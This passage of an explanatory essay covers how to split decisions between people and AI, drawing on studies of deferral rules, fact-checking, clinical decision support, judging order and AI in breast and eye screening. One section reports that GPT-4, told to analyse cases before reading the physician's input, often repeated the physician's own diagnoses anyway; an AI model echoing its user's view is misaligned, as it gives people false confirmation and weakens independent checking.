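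Mozannar and Sontag proved what the best rule is if all mistakes are equally bad. Let *x* be the file, *Y* the right answer and *M* the person's answer. The system should send the case to the person when

P(*M* = *Y* | *x*) ≥ max*ᵧ* P(*Y* = *y* | *x*)

The left side is the person's chance of being right about a file like this one, and the right side is the machine's chance of being right if it gives its most probable answer.

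To learn such a rule, a developer needs past files with the person's decision and the correct answer, but doesn't need to know what else the person knew. If a lender's records showed that officers do unusually well on files with a gap in income, the rule would send the porter's file to an officer, even though the file doesn't explain her leave. A rule based only on the machine's confidence could leave her case to the machine.

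Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should consider the person's strengths when training the classifier. Suppose there are two groups of cases, the expert is always right about the larger group, and a simple model can't fit both. A model trained for the best average accuracy may end up fitting neither group. If the developer takes the expert into account during training, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

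### One curve for the person, one for the machine

A person's chance of being right also depends on what the AI tells them, and nobody can test every way of telling them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reduces the problem to a single curve, *V*(*x*). In the August 2026 version, the AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. The machine alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The machine should decide the case whenever that probability is higher than *V*(*x*).

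Suppose *x* is 0.95 and *V*(*x*) is 0.88. The machine gets 95 in 100 such statements right and people get 88, so the machine should decide. If *x* is 0.60 and *V*(*x*) is 0.70, a person should decide, because people get 70 in 100 right and the machine gets 60. The choice depends on people's accuracy as well as the machine's confidence, so if people were right 97% of the time when they saw "95%", they should decide those cases too.

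A person who sees the AI's estimate, such as "95%", can copy it, so a perfect reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone. The argument for automating cases where the AI is confident therefore depends on the mistakes people make when using the AI and the cost of their time.

The rule above treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a lender wouldn't. A lender that refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 15% acts as if a default costs it nearly six times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. Its most doubtful decisions are therefore about applicants near 15%, not those near 50%. The porter's 22% is fairly close to the limit, so she may be an applicant an officer should see.

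The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the mix of AI predictions behind it. If that holds, a designer can measure *V* once and predict the results of untested arrangements. The assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, but in the fact-checking experiment their judgments were only weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

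### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could search the web. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements, and for each one they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%).

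That near-tie averaged out large differences. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants did worse than the AI. In between, they did better. At 0.5, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5.

The researchers used this curve to choose policies and predict how accurate each would be. In September 2024 they tested five of these policies on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

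| Who decides? | What do people see? | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people | The share of their statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
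| People | The share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people.

Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When the AI is unsure, its probability gives people little information. People were still useful, since the best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. A statistical formula that combined each participant's answer with the AI's would have reached about 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two would have added little.

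If a person must decide every case, the best policy is to show them the AI's probability each time. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with deciding without it, and showing the probability as a traffic light worked as well as showing the exact figure.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerating the AI's confidence, to make up for people giving it too little weight, would improve accuracy only while people believed the exaggerated figures. The screen would show, for example, 100% whenever the real figure was 75% or more. Predicted accuracy was 73.5% with the real figures, 74.7% if people believed the exaggerated ones, and 73.3% once they learned to correct for the exaggeration.

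These participants were ordinary members of an online panel checking politically neutral statements. The limits of 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to those people and that task, so a lender or hospital would have to measure its own.

### What a stronger AI leaves for people

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate how the division should change when the AI improves. They made this estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

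| AI | Machine decides every case | People decide every case, with the AI's probability | Best division | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

When Sol can search the web, people should still decide 139 out of 1,000 statements, but they would prevent only three or four mistakes. People helping GPT-4o would decide 455 and prevent about 23. Most of the 139 statements lie near the edges of the range where people do better than Sol, so the two are almost equally good at judging them. If people's time is expensive, it might not be worth asking them at all.

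Nobody has yet tested people with Sol's answers in this task. The estimate assumes that they would respond to "80%" from Sol as the 2024 participants did to "80%" from GPT-4o, although they might trust a newer model more. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key, so Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than measured.

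The people in this estimate can look up little that Sol can't. But a loan officer who has time to telephone the porter keeps an advantage over even a much better model that works only from her file, so the officer's share of cases might shrink more slowly.

### When the AI withholds its answer

A hospital that doesn't want the AI to decide any case alone can still choose when doctors see the AI's answer. Selective prediction shows the answer in some cases and withholds it where it might mislead. Researchers have mostly evaluated this with simulations that assume a doctor who gets no answer will decide as if there were no AI.

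*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case notes based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or several of these at once. They chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six with it. The AI scored each disease separately for each patient. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores and had to confirm beforehand that this message expressed no opinion about the patient.

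The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few correct ones to imitate the mistakes a real system would make. A real system would probably make many more, since it would have to rely on something like the AI's uncertainty to choose which scores to hide.

| Treatment decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its score | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
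|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores got rid of nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The overall seven-point shortfall compared with no AI was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment was. Jabbour and colleagues note that leaving this condition untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, so the higher accuracy might not leave patients better off.

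Clinicians may have read the missing score as a "no", despite the message and the check. They may also have concentrated on the diseases that still had a score. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools might therefore help, but the clinicians who had it were also more often older, male and physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

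An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), had a more encouraging result. People working with wildlife conservation data became significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. That AI either gave its prediction or withheld it entirely, whereas the clinicians saw only some of the three scores and had to interpret what was missing. A hospital might avoid the problem by hiding all of them whenever it hides one, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this.

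*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this problem when choosing which cases to send to a person. The method decides at the same time whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It needs records of how people responded to each kind of display, which few organisations will have.

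### Mistakes that nobody checks

If the machine decides every case where its confidence is 95%, about 5 in 100 of those decisions will be wrong, and no person will see them beforehand. Sending those cases to people would not necessarily reduce the errors, because people also make confident mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true.

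The choice between person and machine matters more when some mistakes are far worse than others. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) notes that AI can make catastrophic errors which people are better placed to detect. Under a rule that only counts mistakes, one disaster is preferable to two trivial errors. An organisation can give the disaster more weight in the rule, but only if it has anticipated that kind of disaster.

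The probabilities also have to stay calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o against tens of thousands of statements with known answers, and they suggest recalibrating when conditions change slowly. In a sudden recession, a lender would not yet know which new borrowers will repay. Borrowers rated 95% likely to repay might now have only an 85% chance, and loan officers would be reviewing the less certain cases instead. The lender could also have them review a random sample of the confident cases, and it would eventually learn which approved borrowers repaid.

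### Tired people and lopsided queues

People's accuracy can also change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of the women without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.70% by late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy would send them too many cases late in the morning. The paper proposes a rule that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases when accuracy falls. It beat ordinary deferral rules on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. It also needs quick feedback, which may not be available in work like lending, where mistakes may take years to show.

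Selective automation may tire people by removing the easy cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* therefore treats each referral as adding to the person's workload and affecting how well they judge later cases. This method, too, has been tested only on simulated people.

The cases that reach people may also be an unusual mix. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three common deferral rules send people disproportionately many cases of whatever was rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images belonged to the rare class. When the rules could send 10% of all X-rays to people, they sent between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. That may be sensible, since the model finds those cases hard, but it changes the mix of cases people see.

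Pesenti and colleagues tested whether this matters by having 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed them, but only 62% when nine in ten did. They also recognised a smaller share of the galaxies that were not smooth when those were in the majority. After a long run of the same answer, participants became more likely to switch to the wrong one, which suggests they expected a more even mix.

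These volunteers weren't experts, got no feedback, and hadn't been told what mix of cases to expect. Telling people the mix may help. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who judged only the uncertain statements knew that 57% of those statements were true, and they did about as well as predicted.

### Laws that want a person in every decision

Selective automation is hard to reconcile with rules that require a person in every significant decision. The cases the machine decides are solely automated, so they need the legal safeguards and, in the EU, an exception to Article 22.

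If a lender instead involves a person in every case, accuracy may fall. In the fact-checking experiment, doing so lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, even though people could see the AI's probability. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the estimated loss is 3.7 points, so the loss grows as the AI improves. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of dignity, but the requirement is harder to defend if the law is meant to prevent mistakes, at least for tasks where people have no information of their own.

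A lender could compromise by automating only one kind of outcome. Agarwal and colleagues work out a policy that lets the machine label a statement true but never false. The machine would decide alone when it put the probability that a statement was true above 0.58, and people would judge the rest without seeing that probability. A lender could similarly approve the safest applicants automatically and have an officer decide before anyone is refused. An automatic approval may still count as a solely automated decision, but few borrowers would want to contest it.

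The porter's file would then reach an officer who could still approve her loan. But most of that officer's queue would be people the model rates as bad risks, and after refusing forty in a row, the officer may not judge her file well.

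## Should the person judge before or after seeing the algorithm's answer?

The lender still has to decide when the officer reviewing the porter's file sees the score of 22%. In an AI-first workflow, it is on the screen from the start, while in a human-first workflow, the officer records a view before seeing it. The officer has the score when making the final decision either way, but only the human-first workflow records what the officer thought without it.

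The extra step is usually meant to avoid anchoring, which the Dutch data protection authority warns about. An officer who starts from 22% may adjust it a little for the six-month gap and stop there. The same officer, starting from the file, might have said 10%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's. They moved towards it whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

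A person's own first answer can also anchor them. People dislike reversing a decision, they look for evidence that they were right, and reopening a finished case takes effort. *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, adds that advice given after a person has decided makes any contradiction obvious, and that senior experts may see this as a threat to their standing. Having the person judge first therefore replaces one anchor with another, and improves decisions only if the person's first answer is a better anchor than the algorithm's.

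### Nineteen radiologists and forty dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, while eight had to record their own findings before they could reveal it.

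The AI-first radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, and the human-first radiologists on 89%. The gap is small partly because most findings were plainly absent. When the AI had flagged a finding, AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%.

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings just above and just below the 60% line. The AI scored these findings nearly the same, but only those above the line had a triangle. AI-first radiologists reported more findings than human-first radiologists above the line (48% against 40%) and fewer below it (20% against 25%), so the triangle itself seems to have influenced them.

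The human-first radiologists made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Similarly, shoppers in *First Impressions* (2026) who saw an AI summary after other customers' reviews often didn't change their opinion at all.

The human-first radiologists also seemed less worried about disagreeing with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. The human-first radiologists may have considered the case settled by the time they saw the AI's answers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording a view first took no extra time overall, but human-first radiologists often spent little of that time on the AI's answers.

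Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first, and the AI alone scored 94%. On findings where experts seldom disagree, AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and human-first radiologists 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Judging first made radiologists somewhat less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. With 19 participants, these differences in accuracy could easily be chance.

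*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a larger experiment, in which 240 trainee teachers were assigned to judge before seeing an AI's recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. Those who judged first were less susceptible to misleading recommendations. Half of the recommendations were misleading, so scepticism was unusually useful. The teachers who judged first also wrote an answer, committed to it and reviewed it in a separate stage, so the order alone may not explain the result.

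### Physicians and a talkative AI

An AI that gives reasons may be harder to ignore than a red triangle. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to make its own diagnoses, compare them with the physician's, and criticise both. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked 254 cases.

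The 27 AI-first physicians scored 85% on average, and the 43 human-first physicians scored 82%. Before consulting the AI, the human-first group had scored 75% using only conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for human-first to an eight-point advantage for AI-first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points.

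AI-first physicians did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (*p* = 0.026). These are the answers that would affect a patient's care, but they account for only 4 of the 19 marks. The advantage could be as small as one point, and this was one of several comparisons. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so the result is a reason to run a larger trial.

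Neither group did better than the AI alone. The AI scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so 90% is probably the median and 87% the mean.

These human-first physicians were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI's explanations may have helped, but the task and the profession also differed.

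### When the AI has seen the physician's answer

Human-first physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had foreseen that these answers could influence the AI's analysis, so they instructed it to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information", according to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*.

The instruction often failed to keep the AI's list independent. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, but in 3% when it hadn't. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

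A physician who sees the AI list the same three diagnoses will probably feel more confident, even if the AI has only repeated them. The physician would then be counting their own opinion twice, which is an extreme form of correlation neglect. This also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the AI-first physicians got an independent opinion from the AI, while many of the human-first physicians may not have. That could partly explain why the human-first physicians did worse on the final diagnosis.

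A hospital could avoid the problem by running the AI on the case and saving its answer before entering the physician's. The porter's lender doesn't need this precaution if its model calculates the 22% from her file alone.

### Forcing people to think

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several "cognitive forcing" methods. *Towards the New XAI*, a 2024 paper on explainable AI by Le, Miller and colleagues, describes how people had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, ask for the recommendation, or wait 30 seconds. These methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also made them trust the AI less. The 2021 results pooled on-demand advice with other methods, so they don't show whether giving advice only on request works by itself.

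*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compares showing people an AI's verdict automatically with showing it only on request. Members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half. They asked only 27% of the time, usually when they were unsure and so more willing to follow the AI. By not asking more often, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the verdict.

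In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but for some pairs had to request a similarity score for the faces. They seemed to request it when they doubted the verdict, and the score didn't seem to reassure them. When the verdict was right, they did worse on the pairs where they had requested the score.

In the last experiment, 86 participants decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they changed their answer 44% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, marginally above the AI's own but not significantly better than when participants saw every verdict from the start.

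If the person and the AI make the same mistake, this method gives no warning, and better advice can't fix that. Participants independently made the AI's mistake in 26% of the cases where it was wrong. In about another 12%, they started with the right answer but switched to the AI's wrong one. They ended up wrong in about 38% of these cases, compared with about 28% when they saw the AI's verdict from the start. Only three in every forty verdicts were wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this difference was significant.

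This kind of shared mistake could harm the porter. An officer who reads her file, worries about the gap and refuses her would get no warning, because the recommendation based on her score is also to refuse.

### Evidence instead of an answer

Tim Miller, who co-wrote *Towards the New XAI*, has proposed removing the recommendation. In his "evaluative AI", the person considers a possible answer and the system offers evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for influenza.

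Le and colleagues built a version that calculates a weight for each piece of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | any other hypothesis)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 40% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of all others. The fact that a house is old then has a weight of log 2 in favour of "low price". If only 10% of low-priced houses were old, the weight would be −log 2.

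In one study, 302 members of the public judged whether twelve houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on every price |
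|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others.

This result is encouraging, but the AI's poor record contributed to it. Compared with a recommendation, evaluative AI reduced one kind of mistake by about 21 percentage points and increased the other by about 7. If those rates stayed the same, the two effects would cancel out with an AI that was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes of these two kinds in total. However, people might respond differently to an AI with a better record.

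Hiding the recommendation does not make the person's judgment independent either, because people can usually work out the AI's answer by adding up the weights. For one house, all the evidence supported "medium" and every participant chose it, but the correct answer was "high". The method may also be harder to use in medicine, where a doctor might never think to ask about the right diagnosis.

### What patients prefer

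Patients may care about the order even if it makes little difference to accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis.

In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision fell from 5.37 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale when the AI suggested a diagnosis. The second, with 570 participants, also varied the timing. Trust was 4.87 when the physician looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together, 5.35 when the physician formed a view first, and 5.17 with no AI. Timing made almost no difference when the AI only highlighted features (5.51 and 5.54).

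Several participants said they wanted two separate opinions and worried that the AI's opinion would influence the physician. They didn't know whether the AI was right, so their trust doesn't show which order produces better diagnoses. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice also varied less than their trust. The participants were mostly students and young employees, with an average age of about 25, and many real eye patients are much older.

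In the human-first version, the physician also gave the patient an opinion before consulting the AI. A hospital that had physicians judge first without telling patients might therefore gain no trust.

### Choosing an order

Whether AI-first work leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *p*. Let *g* be the accuracy people gain from seeing the answer first when the AI is right, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. AI-first is more accurate when

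*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

In Fogliato and colleagues' results for the findings experts seldom dispute, *g* was 2 points and *l* was 4. With those values, AI-first is better when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The AI was right 94% of the time across all findings, and at that accuracy human-first would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did about eight times as much harm as ignoring a right one. These figures are too imprecise for a hospital to rely on, but a hospital could measure its own in a small trial.

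Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control and health care, where scepticism is useful, and immediate advice where speed matters more. They also note that when an algorithm is far more accurate than people, as in face matching, ignoring it is the bigger danger. These two points conflict at passport control, which is high-risk but relies on face matching. The algorithm's accuracy seems the better guide there, unless letting one impostor through is far worse than delaying many honest travellers.

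Human-first is therefore most suitable when the person is at least as accurate as the AI, when the person has contextual information, or when nobody has yet tested the AI on local cases. AI-first is more suitable when the AI is clearly better and the person has only the same file or image as the AI, though that situation again raises the question of whether to involve a person at all.

A person's independent judgement can be valuable even if they never change it, but the organisation loses most of that value if it discards the judgement. A hospital could combine it with the AI's answer by formula, or send disagreements to another doctor, as in double reading. These methods are less useful when people see the AI's answer first, because their answers become more alike. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 0.49 among those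 who judged first, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A lender could also compare loan officers' first answers with their final ones to see whether the algorithm's score improves their decisions.

It doesn't need to collect first judgments for every file. It could ask for them on a random sample, and on files where an officer might learn something by telephone, such as the porter's. Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer would help her most if the officer rang before writing anything down. An officer who only read the file might record a refusal because of the gap, and then take the 22% as confirmation.

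## At what stage of care should clinicians be involved?

A lender makes one main decision about the porter, but hospitals and insurers make many decisions about each patient. A woman might go for screening with no symptoms, get a diagnosis, become seriously ill on a ward, and then wait to hear whether her insurer will pay. A clinician can get involved early or late at each of these stages, and the consequences of getting involved late differ between them.

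### Screening: two readers, one or none

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that if one or both suspect cancer, the case usually goes to a further discussion to decide whether to call the woman back. This takes a lot of expert time, yet fewer than 1% of British scans show signs of the disease, according to Zhang (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

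An AI system can sort mammograms so that two radiologists read the suspicious ones and one reads the rest. It can also replace one of the two readers on every scan. In both cases, a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, but if the AI clears low-risk scans by itself, no radiologist sees those scans.

The evidence is strongest for sorting. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a system in which AI assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The results are compatible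 with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%. The trial therefore shows that the AI system is not much worse than double reading on this measure, but not that it is better.

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less to read. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If some of the extra 76 would never have harmed anyone, the improvement is smaller than it looks. The trial also tested the AI's sorting of scans and its marks on them together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

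### Scans that no radiologist reads

The German study PRAIM gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious scans, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist only if he or she had already read the scan and found nothing. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called women back at about the same rate.

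Among women screened with AI, radiologists called back 1,905 whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, or about one in 95, had cancer. After accepting safety-net alerts, radiologists called back 541 women and found 204 cancers, or more than one in three, so their time was better spent on the alerts.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. The reading workload would have fallen by 57% and callbacks by 15%, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than with two radiologists and no AI.

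That estimate may be too favourable. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag, and typically spent 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on untagged ones. In the comparison group, where neither reader used the AI display, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal. With the display, they found 20 among 154,891, a little over half the rate. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the tag may not be the cause. But readers who trusted the tag may have missed cancers they would otherwise have caught. If so, counting the cancers they found understates what an attentive reader adds.

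The researchers adjusted statistically for the radiologists' choices, but PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and several of its authors work for the AI's maker. Much of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread and may never do so.

The AI's mistakes can also take years to discover. The NHS invites women for screening every three years, according to *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, so a woman whose cancer the AI misses might not have another scan until her next invitation unless she develops symptoms. British researchers are being cautious. At least one radiologist will read every scan in EDITH, a trial that plans to invite nearly 700,000 women and has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential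 but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

AI can also give clinicians more to do at a point where they would normally stop. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

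### What a missed cancer costs

How many scans a radiologist should read depends partly on what mistakes cost. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements for an American hospital, where one radiologist normally reads each scan. In the first, radiologists read every scan; in the second, AI decides every case; and in the third, AI clears the low-risk scans and radiologists read the rest.

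Applied to a single scan, their formulas give a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that the woman has cancer, a radiologist should read the scan when

*p* × *s* × (*L* − *F*) > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *s* is the share of cancers the radiologist catches, *f* is the share of healthy women they call back, *R* is the cost of a reading, *F* is the cost of follow-up tests, and *L* is the cost of a missed cancer. The left side is the hospital's expected saving from catching a cancer, and the right side is the cost of the reading plus the expected cost of follow-up tests after a false alarm.

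The paper puts *s* at 85.6%, *f* at 9.5% and *R* at $167. If follow-up costs $1,900, near the middle of its range, and a missed cancer costs $756,156, a radiologist should read any scan with more than about a 1 in 1,850 chance of cancer. If a missed cancer costs $1,157,866, the limit drops to about 1 in 2,850, so the AI clears fewer scans. More scans exceed the limit in groups with high prevalence, the share of women who have cancer. In *Collaborative Strategy Involving AI, Human Task-Sharing Could Help Minimize Mammogram Costs*, Ahsen told The ASCO Post that task-sharing works best at low or moderate prevalence, and that high-prevalence groups may need more reliance on experts.

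The researchers tested the arrangements on 25,657 mammograms and 18 algorithms from a contest held in 2016 and 2017. Sharing the work with the best algorithm cut costs by about 30% when algorithms and lawsuits were cheap, and by 17.5% when both were expensive. No algorithm in that contest outperformed the radiologists. The model also implies that a sufficiently accurate AI should decide every scan, and that the accuracy required is higher where radiologists are better. Sharing the work may therefore not be the best arrangement with current AI.

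This model sets the hospital's legal cost for a missed cancer at the average payout on a claim. Many missed cancers never lead to a claim, so this probably overstates what the hospital pays. The figure also leaves out the harm to the woman. If courts held AI to a stricter standard than doctors, the model would send more scans to radiologists even if patients were no safer.

Letting AI clear scans without a radiologist can save money but reduce the health benefit of screening. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the strategy that saved the most on screening had AI alone clear the low-risk scans and one radiologist read the others. But it cut the health gain over ordinary double reading from 10.8 to 5.2 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. By contrast, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer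 Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled AI reading alone and found that it missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for double reading, but raised many more false alarms. In that case, a radiologist could be more useful for checking the scans AI flags than the ones it clears.

### Diagnosis without a clinician

Testing for diabetic eye disease already works this way in some American clinics. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness if doctors find the damage in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image, according to MDedge. Staff photograph the eye, and the software returns either a positive result with a referral to an eye specialist or a negative result with the instruction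 to "rescreen in 12 months", as quoted in ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

In the main trial, with 900 patients, the device detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease. The device refers 87 of them, along with 84 patients who don't need a referral. The specialist can correct all 84 false alarms but never sees the 13 patients whom the device wrongly clears, so the decision about them is solely automated.

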